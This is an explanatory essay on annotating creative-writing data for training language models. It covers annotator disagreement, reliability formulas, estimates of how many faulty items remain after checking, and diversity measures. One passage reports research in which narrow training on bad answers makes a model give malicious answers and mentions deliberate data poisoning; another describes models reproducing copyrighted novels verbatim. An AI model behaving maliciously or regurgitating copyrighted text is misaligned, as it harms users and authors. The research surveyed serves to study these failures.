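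Readers disagreed about the quality of writing long before language models. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton gave 300 student essays to 53 readers from six occupations, including English teachers, lawyers and business executives. The readers graded the essays from 1 to 9 by their own standards, and about a third of the essays received all nine grades. A few eccentric readers out of 53 are enough to produce that spread, so the median correlation between two readers, 0.31, is a better measure of agreement. The readers fell into five groups, which seemed to care most about ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively.

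### Disagreement as error

Agreement may be low because annotators make mistakes. For example, annotators who pass Elizabeth Bennet's remark about the elopement have missed an error.

Some evidence suggests that careful reading leads annotators to agree. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read two model responses before choosing one. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to reread, while those who disagreed were more likely to switch back and forth between the responses at least twice. The switching may indicate indecision, but it could also mean that the two responses were about equally good.

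Clear definitions also seem to help. The coders in *The human-authorship halo* reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether an explanation mentioned formal constraints, which is a fairly concrete question. But people can also agree on qualities that are hard to define. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, identified concepts, such as "comic voice", that one language model struggles to convey to another in words. People reach at least moderate agreement on 76% of them. For such qualities, examples in the instructions may help more than another definition.

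Developers also have a practical reason to suspect error first. If annotators can defend any verdict as a matter of taste, developers have no grounds for rejecting careless work.

But instructions don't always produce agreement. Modarres and colleagues gave their students a calibration session and a rubric, and the students still agreed poorly about originality. Agreement can also rise for bad reasons, as it did when crowd workers followed GPT-4's suggested labels. If a developer sets a target for alpha, annotators may learn to guess what the others will say.

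### Disagreement as taste

The other explanation is that competent readers want different things. In *Agreement is Overrated* (2019), Amidei, Piwek and Willis argued that people will always vary in how they interpret language, so low agreement does not prove that the data are unreliable. They recommended reporting correlations alongside agreement, because correlations can show that two annotators rank texts in the same order even if one gives lower scores.

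In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied disputed items in preference data for general chat. They attributed most disputes to causes such as vague prompts and differing tastes in style, and fewer to annotators' mistakes. Given a vague prompt such as "a story about my grandmother", one annotator may expect a tribute and another a comedy. A clearer prompt would end the dispute, but neither annotator has made a mistake.

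*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found similar differences in fiction. Seven undergraduates, selected partly for their experience of reviewing short stories, compared 60 pairs of roughly 500-word stories, all by recent models. The average alpha was 0.07. In one pair, two readers both felt that the first story was only the beginning of something longer, but they disagreed about how much this mattered. One still chose the first story because the second seemed "very nonsensical". The other preferred the second, calling it "very cute".

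Reducing readers' judgments to a single label discards their disagreement. If four out of seven readers like a story, a majority vote gives it the same passing label in the training data as a story that all seven liked.

Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, argue that disagreement in another field also reflects differences in taste. Experts scored 307 model-written product ideas on criteria such as innovativeness and market size. Alpha ranged from −0.28 to 0.48 across criteria and technical fields. The researchers point out that the experts agreed more about which ideas were above average, measured as the number of ideas both experts favoured divided by the number at least one favoured. But two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure, and some of the reported values are close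 to that.

Their other evidence is better. They gave a language model examples of one expert's past scores and asked it to predict that expert's scores for new ideas. On most criteria, its predictions were better than when the examples came from other experts, which would be hard to explain if the experts were scoring at random. Part of the improvement could come from learning how harsh each expert was. When the researchers compared only which ideas were in the top half, an expert's own past scores still gave better predictions on four of the six criteria. On innovativeness, where the experts agreed relatively well, other experts' scores were clearly more useful.

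### Asking the same person twice

A single round of verdicts can't show which explanation is right. An annotator's score reflects qualities that most readers would recognise, the annotator's own taste, and any slips made that day. Taste and slips look the same until the annotator judges the story again. A developer can find out by adding some old stories to a later batch and calculating two correlations:

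- b, between two annotators' scores for the same stories;
- w, between one annotator's first and second scores for the same stories.

If tastes are stable and slips don't repeat, the variation in scores divides into three parts:

- shared judgement = b
- personal taste = w − b
- error = 1 − w

Suppose two teams report the same low agreement, with b at 0.2. If w is 0.7 for the first team, 20% of the variation is shared judgement, 50% is taste and 30% is error. Better instructions can't remove more than the 30%, so the developer should decide whose taste matters. If w is only 0.3 for the second team, error accounts for 70% of the variation and taste for 10%, so the developer should look at the workload and the instructions.

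Few studies of creative text collect the data for this calculation. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) comes close. Annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Different annotators had agreed less about meaning than about form, but individuals were about as consistent on both, as one would expect if each person read the texts in their own consistent way. But 24 cases is a very small sample, and judging how similar two stories are is probably easier than judging their quality.

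The evidence for taste is easy to overstate when readers don't judge the same pairs a second time. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had no second round, but it argues that its readers were applying real standards, partly because all seven agreed about three of the 60 pairs. Seven people flipping coins would all agree on about one pair in 60 on average, so three is not very strong evidence.

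The researchers also kept a reader who spent a median of 108 seconds on each pair of stories. Each pair averaged about 1,070 words, so finishing both stories in that time would require reading nearly 600 words a minute, even with no time spent on the six questions. They note that this reader was an English major and professional reader, and that removing their votes changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. But removing someone who clicked at random would have changed the results by only about one point, so this test can't show whether the reader was fast or careless.

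The link between each reader's answers is better evidence. The readers chose the better story on five specific qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and also chose an overall favourite. For six of the seven readers, the overall choice matched the choice on at least one quality fairly closely (kappa 0.47 to 0.83), and that quality differed from reader to reader. This makes random clicking unlikely for most of them, but it doesn't show that they would make the same choices a week later, because a reader who has picked a favourite may tick the same story for everything else.

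Repeated verdicts can mislead as well. Annotators may remember their first answer or repeat the same mistake, such as believing that Elizabeth already knows about the elopement, and the calculation would count that mistake as taste. The developer can test for such mistakes by showing the annotator the relevant page of the novel. An annotator who was mistaken will usually change the verdict, while one who finds Elizabeth's reply dull will keep it.

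A reader who changes a rating hasn't necessarily made an error. In *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), readers gave stories an initial creativity rating and another after reflection. Their scores rose by 0.30 points for stories with a clinical tone and fell by 0.21 for melancholy ones. Neither set of scores is obviously right, but a developer whose users will read a bedtime story once should probably trust the initial ratings.

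### What averaging buys

Adding annotators makes the average score more reliable. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average of k annotators from the reliability r of one:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2, the results are:

| Annotators | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |

Reliability here is roughly the correlation the developer could expect between this team's averages and those of a second team of the same size. The first few annotators raise it the most, and the last six in the table raise it by only 0.09.

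The number of readers needed grows quickly when the stories are hard to tell apart. An earlier study used the same five qualities as *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* to rate a more varied set of stories, some by people and some by weaker models. One reader's reliability was 0.24, so 13 readers would have been enough for a combined reliability of 0.8. In the later paper, with stories from recent models, one reader's reliability was 0.08, so 46 would be needed. The comparison is not exact, because the earlier readers gave scores and the later ones chose between two stories, but better drafting models probably make reliable judgments harder to get.

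No developer will pay for 16 readings of every item. For the general samples in DeepSeek-R1's training data, that would cost about $7.4 million at $35 an hour. It makes more sense to have a large panel read a few hundred stories, for example to choose between two drafting prompts, and to have two or three annotators read the rest.

The formula also assumes that annotators' errors are independent. If they all prefer longer stories, adding more annotators makes the combined ratings more reliable but doesn't remove the bias toward length.

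### When a reliable average is the wrong target

Averaging readers' scores cancels out differences in taste along with mistakes, and a developer may want to keep the differences in taste. Suppose ten readers score two horror stories from 1 to 9. All ten give the first story a 5. Five give the second a 9, and the other five give it a 1. Both stories average 5, but half the readers loved the second one, and nobody loved the first. If a hundred readers split the same way, the average would be more reliable but still wouldn't show the split.

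*Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* found this kind of split in real ratings. Readers mostly agreed about the stories with the highest average scores and disagreed much more about those in the middle, where an average of about 4.5 often meant that readers were divided. This is partly arithmetic, since a story can average close to the maximum only if almost everyone gives it a high score. A developer should still look at the individual scores before discarding a story with a middling average as mediocre.

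A close vote on taste is not enough on its own to justify rejecting a story. If three annotators like it and two don't, another five could easily reverse the result. This is because if a single annotator's rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of five ratings has a reliability of only 0.56.

The developer should also store each annotator's verdict with the story, not only the final pass, because a later team can't recover five separate verdicts from their average.

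## Calculating how many faulty items remain after the check

A developer can estimate how many faulty items got past the annotators when the faults are matters of fact, such as a broken word limit, a contradiction, or Elizabeth Bennet knowing about the elopement on the night of the ball, before it happens. Dullness is not a fault of this kind, because readers can keep disagreeing about whether a story is dull.

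The calculation only makes sense if every item has a right answer, even one that nobody has found yet, and there is no right answer to whether a story is good enough. Suppose a panel of horror readers rejects 10% of the stories, and an annotator working alone rejects 70% of those. The 70% is how often the annotator agrees with that panel on the stories it rejected, and a panel of editors would produce a different figure for the same annotator. A developer can still use a panel's majority in place of the truth, but the result will be the share of remaining stories that the panel would have rejected.

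### When annotators read every item

The calculation needs three numbers:

- f, the share of drafts that are faulty before the check;
- c, the catch rate, which is the share of faulty drafts that the annotator rejects;
- r, the false rejection rate, which is the share of good drafts that the annotator rejects.

A share f(1 − c) of all drafts is faulty and passes, while a share (1 − f)(1 − r) is good and passes. The residual fault rate is the share of faulty items among everything that passed:

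residual fault rate = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]

Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are faulty, and the annotator catches 70% of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Three faulty drafts and 81 good ones pass, so 3 of the 84 items in the finished set are faulty, or about 3.6%. If the annotator catches only 40%, six faulty drafts pass and the rate is about 6.9%.

Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for medical screening. In the terms of *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, c is the test's sensitivity, 1 − r is its specificity, and the residual fault rate is 1 minus the negative predictive value.

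A second annotator can greatly reduce the number of faulty drafts that pass. If the second annotator has the same rates as the first, the two work independently, and the developer discards any draft that either rejects, a faulty draft passes only when both miss it. That happens 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. But both must also accept a good draft, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the developer loses 19% of the good drafts.

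| Check of 100 drafts, 10 of them faulty | Faulty drafts that pass | Good drafts that pass | Residual fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator who catches 70% | 3.0 | 81.0 | 3.6% |
| One annotator who catches 40% | 6.0 | 81.0 | 6.9% |
| Two annotators who each catch 70%, independently | 0.9 | 72.9 | 1.2% |
| Two annotators who each catch 70% and miss the same faults | 3.0 | 72.9 | 4.0% |

In the last row, adding the second annotator slightly raises the share of faulty drafts among those kept. Both annotators miss the same three faulty drafts, but each rejects some good drafts that the other accepts, so those three remain in a smaller set.

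Real annotators probably fall between the last two rows. Suppose 2 of the 10 faulty drafts contain errors like Elizabeth's remark, which only someone who knows the novel well would notice. Each annotator catches seven of the other eight, so the catch rate is still 70%. Two annotators then leave a residual fault rate of about 2.8%. Adding a third raises it to 3.0%, because the third person finds almost nothing new and rejects more good drafts. Giving the annotators a page on what Elizabeth knows by the night of the ball would help more than adding a third annotator.

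Sending disputed drafts to an adjudicator reduces the number of good drafts thrown away. With two independent annotators, about 20 of the 100 drafts would get one acceptance and one rejection, and 16 of those would be good. An adjudicator who always decided correctly would save all 16 and lower the residual fault rate to 1.0%.

Better drafts also reduce the number of faulty items that remain. If only 5% of the drafts are faulty, a single annotator with the original rates leaves about 1.7% faulty. If changing the drafting prompt can halve the number of faults, it may well be cheaper than a second reading of the whole set.

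### Measuring the catch rate with planted faults

A 70% catch rate may be optimistic for fiction. The developer can measure the actual rate by counting how many gold items with planted faults the annotators reject. The clean versions, which should go to different annotators, give the false rejection rate.

*Lost in Stories* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which a language model wrote 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies. Human experts found 171 of them (17.1%), while an automatic checker found 550. The experts caught between 4.5% and 31.5%, depending on the kind of inconsistency. With a catch rate of 17.1% and the same false rejection rate as before, if 10% of drafts were faulty before the check, 9.3% of those that passed would be faulty.

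That comparison is a little unfair to the experts. The stories averaged five inconsistencies each, and an annotator who only has to accept or reject a story needs to find just one. If the experts had an equal and independent chance of spotting each inconsistency, they would have found at least one in about 61% of the stories.

The English majors in *Finding Flawed Fictions* did better on short stories averaging about 730 words. They were right 76% of the time about whether a story contained a plot hole. About half of the stories were faulty, so accuracy was roughly (c + 1 − r) / 2, and the catch rate c was about 52 percentage points above the false rejection rate r. If the students wrongly flagged 10% of the clean stories, for example, they caught about 62% of the faulty ones. They erred mostly by overlooking details. They knew they were looking for plot holes, so an annotator with six questions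 to answer may well catch fewer.

Planted faults need checking as well. The annotators who verified the same researchers' planted plot holes accepted only about 70% of them as real, even after an automatic filter had removed the weakest. If the developer counts the rest as faults, readers' measured catch rate will be too low. But even if only 70% of the inconsistencies in *Lost in Stories* were real, the experts' catch rate would be just 24%.

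The planted faults should also resemble the drafting model's own mistakes. Nearly every annotator will notice if Elizabeth has a mobile phone, but that is little evidence that they would catch the elopement. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, did this for arithmetic. They read 30 of a model's wrong solutions, sorted the errors into six kinds, and wrote a program to insert the same kinds into correct solutions. The six kinds covered 93.5% of the 601 wrong solutions they had collected. A developer could do the same with rejected role-play replies, although a person would probably have to write the faults.

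Even with realistic faults, a small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If annotators catch 70 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 61% to 79%. In the original example, that range corresponds to a residual fault rate between 2.5% and 4.6%.

Unless a study plants faults in the data, it has no record of the ones its readers missed. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers and an automatic judge looked for consistency errors in 36 stories. The paper treated the readers' final verdicts as the truth, and so counted four false alarms and one miss against the judge. Some of those false alarms could easily be real errors that the readers overlooked.

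### Working back from the rejection rate

In the first example, the annotator rejects 16 of the 100 drafts: seven faulty ones and nine good ones. A developer who took this to mean that 16% of the drafts were faulty would be wrong by more than half. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the derivation. If q is the share of drafts that the annotator rejects, then

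q = cf + r(1 − f)

and solving for f gives

f = (q − r) / (c − r)

With q = 0.16, c = 0.7 and r = 0.1, the true fault rate is 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%. The formula fails if c equals r, because an annotator who rejects good and faulty drafts equally often provides no information about how many are faulty.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false rejection rate. Suppose the annotator rejects 10 of 100 clean stories, and the developer estimates r from that result. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and within that margin f could be anything from almost zero to 18%, even if the developer knows c exactly. With 400 clean stories, the range narrows to between 5% and 14%. Using this formula therefore requires many more clean stories than a simple test of annotators.

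Published confidence intervals don't fully solve this problem. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, several common methods treat c and r as known. Rogan and Gladen's method allows for uncertainty about them but performs poorly. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible values of c and r and report the full range of results.

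### When annotators read only a sample

If a developer can't have people read everything, it can have them read a random sample of the finished set. Suppose annotators read 300 items and find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. So the developer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the set is faulty. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n items with no faults.

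In a set the size of DeepSeek-R1's 177,812 general samples, a 1% fault rate would mean about 1,800 faulty items. If a check of 100 sampled items finds no faults, the set could still contain about 5,300 faulty items.

These limits assume that the annotators catch every fault in the sample. If they catch only 70%, the limit for a sample of 300 rises from 1% to about 1.4%, or roughly 2,500 faulty items. At the 17.1% catch rate in *Lost in Stories*, it would be nearly 6%, or about 10,400 faulty items.

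Developers can also misuse the rule by drawing several samples and reporting only the best one. When 1% of a set is faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no faulty items. If a developer draws ten such samples, the chance that at least one contains no faulty items rises to about 40%, even though the data hasn't improved.

*CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, although its 1,859 items are coding problems, each with a reference solution and a program to test answers. Three experts reviewed a random 300 and judged 89.1% valid. The 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so between 7% and 14% of the whole set, or roughly 140 to 270 problems, is probably faulty. These faults remained after the researchers had run the solutions and had GPT-4o audit every problem. The researchers call their process reliable, which seems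 generous when about one problem in nine is invalid.

The published figure of 89.1% also doesn't match any whole number of problems out of 300. If each expert judged every problem, 802 valid verdicts out of 900 would give that percentage, but the main text doesn't explain how the researchers combined the verdicts.

A random sample is a poor way to look for something rare. Suppose one item in 10,000 is a romantic scene with a character under 18, or about 18 in the whole set. A sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. To have a 95% chance, annotators would need to read about 30,000 items, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each and cost $175,000 at $35 an hour. It makes more sense to have a program find every item that mentions a character's age, a school or a birthday, and have people read those. This search can find far more of the bad items, but the fault rate among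 its results doesn't apply to the rest of the set. Even if it finds nothing, the set may still contain such scenes, written in words the program didn't search for.

The limit also applies only to the batch the sample came from and the faults annotators looked for. A sample of ghost stories checked for contradictions provides no evidence about canon errors, or about next month's batch from a new drafting model. The sample can also miss problems in a small part of the batch. If role-play makes up 5% of the set, a sample of 300 will include only about 15 role-play items, which could all be clean even if 15% of the role-play were faulty. A developer that cares about role-play should sample it separately.

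### How much the remaining faults matter

A residual fault rate of 3.6% would leave about 6,350 faulty items in a set of 177,812. Recent experiments on faulty training data have used mathematics, code, advice and simple language tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about fiction.

In the influential paper *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues got strong results by fine-tuning a model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which suggested that quality matters far more than quantity. Misra and colleagues explain the hypothesis behind this work: a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it how to present an answer. If so, a clumsy style in a story may do much more harm than a wrong date. A set of 1,000 examples is also small enough to check thoroughly. At the same rates, five people could each read every item for a total of about $29,000.

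Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. In coding, an automatic judge rated 3% of the resulting model's answers poor or dangerous when 10% of the training examples were wrong, 5% when 25% were, 10% when 50% were, and 49% when 90% were. The figure for GPT-4o before fine-tuning was 4%.

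The abstract nevertheless says that 10% to 25% of incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance. The top marks offer some support for this: when 10% of the examples were obviously wrong, the number of finance answers rated excellent fell from 89 out of 100 to 16. But the researchers never fine-tuned a model on entirely correct examples, so the drop could come from the fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a company that sells training data.

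Some faulty examples change a model's behavior beyond the skill they teach. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied cases in which narrow training on bad answers makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. To estimate how much of a dataset developers need to verify, the OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. The effect appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad. A pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters had already increased at 5%, before the model misbehaved in tests. The researchers warn that smaller shares can also do harm, since deliberate poisoning works with far fewer examples. They recommend checking data used near the end of training first.

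The harm also depends on the kind of fault. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of wrong answers and of spelling and grammar errors on three small, older models. When 40% of the training answers were wrong, one model's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell from 94% to 58%, while spelling and grammar errors made almost no difference. But those errors were in the text the models read, not in the answers they learned to imitate, so this result doesn't justify including misspelled stories in an SFT set.

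Later training can repair some of the damage if there is an answer key. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mathematics solutions and found that its accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8% as the share of corrupted examples rose from zero to 100%. Reinforcement learning with correct answers then raised it to about 60% at every level of corruption. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that making up to 30% of the key's answers wrong did little harm in most settings. Fiction has no answer key, so a model that has learned to let Elizabeth reveal secrets will stop only if a person or an automatic judge notices and penalises the behaviour.

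These results suggest that a few percent of unrelated errors would probably do little harm. But the errors that get past annotators are probably related, because annotators tend to miss the same kinds. Suppose one item in 20 is a scene in which a character shouldn't know something, and all the faults that remain after the check are characters revealing it anyway. A residual fault rate of 3.6% would then mean that characters reveal what they shouldn't know in 72% of those scenes, and the model would learn that this is normal. The developer should measure the catch rate separately for each kind of fault and compare the number of faults that remain with the number of items in which that fault could occur.

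## What checking one item at a time cannot show

A set of stories could have a residual fault rate of zero and still be poor training data. Suppose 300 of 1,000 ghost stories are about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. An annotator who passes any one of them has made no mistake, because a ghost story about a lighthouse keeper is fine on its own. The problem is the repetition, which an annotator can't notice without knowing about the other stories.

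Annotators won't recognise a fluent paragraph as copied from a novel they have never read, however carefully they check it. A text with no visible fault can still change the behaviour of a model trained on it, and nobody can observe that change until the model has been trained.

### How repetition gets past the annotators

Dividing the work among many people makes repetition harder to notice. If 59 annotators shared DeepSeek-R1's 177,812 general samples, each would read about 3,000. Two nearly identical stories would reach the same person less than 2% of the time, and that person might read them weeks apart.

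Names are the most obvious symptom. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that each model uses certain names especially often, such as Elara for Google's Gemma and Elias for several others. It cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of Elias and lighthouses to 3,053 stories in its post-training data (the data for the stages after pretraining). An annotator checking those stories one at a time could reasonably have approved them all.

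Annotators can also make repetition worse by preferring what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They connect it with findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to process. To measure how typical a response is, they use the probability that a base model, one that has only been through pretraining, gives it:

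r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε

Here r is the score people give response y to prompt x, r_true is how well the response does the task, π_ref is the base model's probability for y, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, the more predictable of two equally good responses gets the higher score.

The researchers tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated general chat responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. From 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings, they estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. People favoured predictable text, though part of the effect may be legitimate, because predictable explanations can also be clearer.

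Reinforcement learning then amplifies the preference. A common form of it maximises the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best possible model under that objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

When several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving the base model's probabilities raised to a power γ greater than 1. Suppose a base model sets 60% of its ghost stories in a lighthouse, 30% in a nursery and 10% on a submarine, and all are equally good. If γ is 2, the trained model's shares are 78%, 20% and 2%. If γ is 5, it sets 97% of the stories in a lighthouse.

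We can't tell from the measured α how large γ is for real stories. Zhang and colleagues measured probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole response. For responses of L tokens, the measured bias would give γ = 1 + α / (βL), which is much closer to 1 for long responses. Typicality bias is probably real, but it may explain less of the repetition in fiction than in one-line jokes.

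A simple accept-or-reject check can have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of drafts use a familiar plot, and annotators pass 90% of those but only 70% of the rest. The familiar plot then makes up 66% of the finished set. If the next model drafts stories in those proportions and annotators check them the same way, the share rises to 71%, and to 76% after a third round.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) describes simulations of this process that use simple mathematical distributions instead of text. Selecting samples close to a verifier's reference made rare kinds rarer. When each round's data replaced the last, the rarest kind disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples. Keeping the earlier data slowed the loss but did not prevent it.

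A developer's own model may not have this problem, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the text they are supposed to match. It also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety during SFT and others during later preference training.

### How alike models' responses are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind of repetition. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, sampling 50 responses per request from each. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Similarity is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

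When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. A developer that uses a second model to draft half its stories may therefore gain less variety than it expects.

The same study collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each of 750 responses from 1 to 5 and 25 people comparing each of 500 pairs. People often disagreed about which response in a pair was better, and some votes split almost evenly. Different responses also often had similar average ratings. A developer that keeps only the response that wins a vote of three annotators will therefore throw away many alternatives that people like about as much.

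Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. The original study compared its scores with those for pairs of responses to unrelated requests, which score about 0.11. Any two answers to the same request will be more alike than that, because they share a topic and usually a format. The critics therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

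Some of the effect survived, as the original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. The critics also re-examined the study's main example, in which models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver", but in a set of 2,150 responses from the original researchers, 90.2% used the river and only 3.3% used weaving. These figures contradict the description of two clusters, but they still show little originality in the models' responses.

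The river is also a very old human metaphor, and nobody knows whether people would have done better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but gave up because they suspected models had written most of the answers. A developer that wants a human baseline may have to use fiction published before chatbots existed or watch people write.

### Measuring variety across a set

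No single number captures variety, because stories can share names, wording or plots independently of one another.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct names | Divide the number of different names by the total number of names | The same plot with a new hero |
| Repeated phrases | Count how many stories contain each run of, say, five words | The same idea in other words |
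| Embedding similarity | Average the similarity of all pairs | Whether stories share an idea or only a topic |
| Effective number of plots | Label each story's plot and see how evenly the labels are spread | Differences too fine for the labels |
| Graph distance | Reduce stories to characters and events, then count the changes that turn one into another | Style, and anything lost in the reduction |

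The effective number of plots is the easiest to interpret:

N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of stories with plot i. If 100 ghost stories divide evenly among four plots, N is 4. If 70 of them share a lighthouse plot and the other three plots have 10 each, N is about 2.6. A developer should also report the share of stories with the most common plot, because a long list of rare plots can raise N even when one plot dominates.

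Graph distance is better at finding the same story in disguise. Sahu and colleagues, who developed the CreativeInstruct training method, had a model reduce each story to a network of characters, places and events. The model replaced names with labels such as "Character1", so changing Elias to Elara made no difference. The distance between two stories is

d(A, B) = number of edits / size of the larger network,

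where the size counts both the items and the links between them. In a test on 100 pairs of stories, this measure was better than measures based on words or meaning at ranking small changes below large ones. However, the model estimates the number of edits instead of counting them exactly, so a person should still read some of the pairs it considers closest.

Every comparison needs the same number of stories from the same prompts because the share of distinct names, for example, tends to fall as a set grows, even if the new stories are as varied as the old ones. The developer can then group the stories by plot, show annotators ten from one group side by side, and limit how many it keeps from that group. People are good at noticing repetition when they see the stories together.

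### Getting some variety back

The easiest remedy is to change the drafting prompt. In Verbalized Sampling, the user prompts the model for several responses at once, each with a probability. Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as prompting for one response at a time. They also calculate that it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

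Asking for probabilities may not be what makes Verbalized Sampling produce more varied answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions that have many correct answers. After 100 answers from GPT-4o, the Verbalized Sampling prompt had covered 78% and the plain request 93%. The comparison didn't test storytelling, but it gives developers a reason to try the simpler prompt first.

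Rewording a request can help too. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for metaphors while discouraging clichés or the most obvious answer, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of classifiable responses. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

CreativeInstruct changes the model instead. The researchers began with a base model, whose writing is more varied, and the chat model made from it, which follows instructions better. A routing program took words from the base model when many continuations were plausible, and took punctuation and more predictable words from the chat model. This produced 12,000 responses to 4,000 writing prompts. The researchers then placed markers around the passages from the base model and fine-tuned the chat model on the result. The finished model inserts the markers itself and runs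 without the base model.

With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of distinct names among stories from the same prompt rose from 18% to 37%. The average difference in meaning between stories, measured with embeddings, rose by 48%. Sahu and colleagues also claim a 63% improvement in structure, but the graph distances in their results rose from 0.366 to 0.545, or 49%. The 63% matches a different measure of variety in the same results.

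An automatic judge scored the more varied stories lower for relevance to the prompt (3.39 out of 5, down from 3.99), though a separate model trained to score writing quality scored them higher. Human readers compared sets of five stories from each model and found the new model's more creative 70% of the time, but more diverse only 57% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split. For the larger Qwen3 32B, training on the same kind of text without the markers produced more variety than training with them on most of the automatic measures.

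### Copied text

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Darcy calls Elizabeth "tolerable, but not handsome enough to tempt me". If a model playing Darcy repeats the line, an annotator who hasn't read the novel might praise the model for inventing a good insult. Austen's work is out of copyright, so the worst outcome is misplaced praise, but if the line came from a living author, the developer may be training its next model to reproduce copyrighted text.

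Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured how much of particular books models can reproduce in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50-token passages from throughout each book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. Even the largest models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first *Harry Potter* novel and George Orwell's *1984*.

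For 42% of that *Harry Potter* novel, the model had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens word for word. That requires an average probability of about 98.6% for each token, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation. The test makes copying easier than in ordinary drafting, because the model starts with a real passage from the book. The model would copy much less often if asked for an original ghost story than if asked to continue a scene at Hogwarts.

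Text-matching software can catch exact copying by dividing a story into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and looking for each run in an index of other texts. It would find "She is tolerable, but not handsome enough to tempt me" if the index included Austen. If the model wrote "pretty" instead of "handsome", the longest matching run would be five words and the software would miss it. Searching for shorter runs would find the altered line, but also thousands of harmless phrases such as "at the end of the day".

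The software also can't find a book that isn't in its index. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches a model's own training data for exact matches, but this works only if the developer can search that data. Neither kind of search will detect a story that borrows a novel's plot and characters but none of its sentences. Embeddings can find some close paraphrases, and a well-read editor may recognise a borrowed plot, but only from a book they know.

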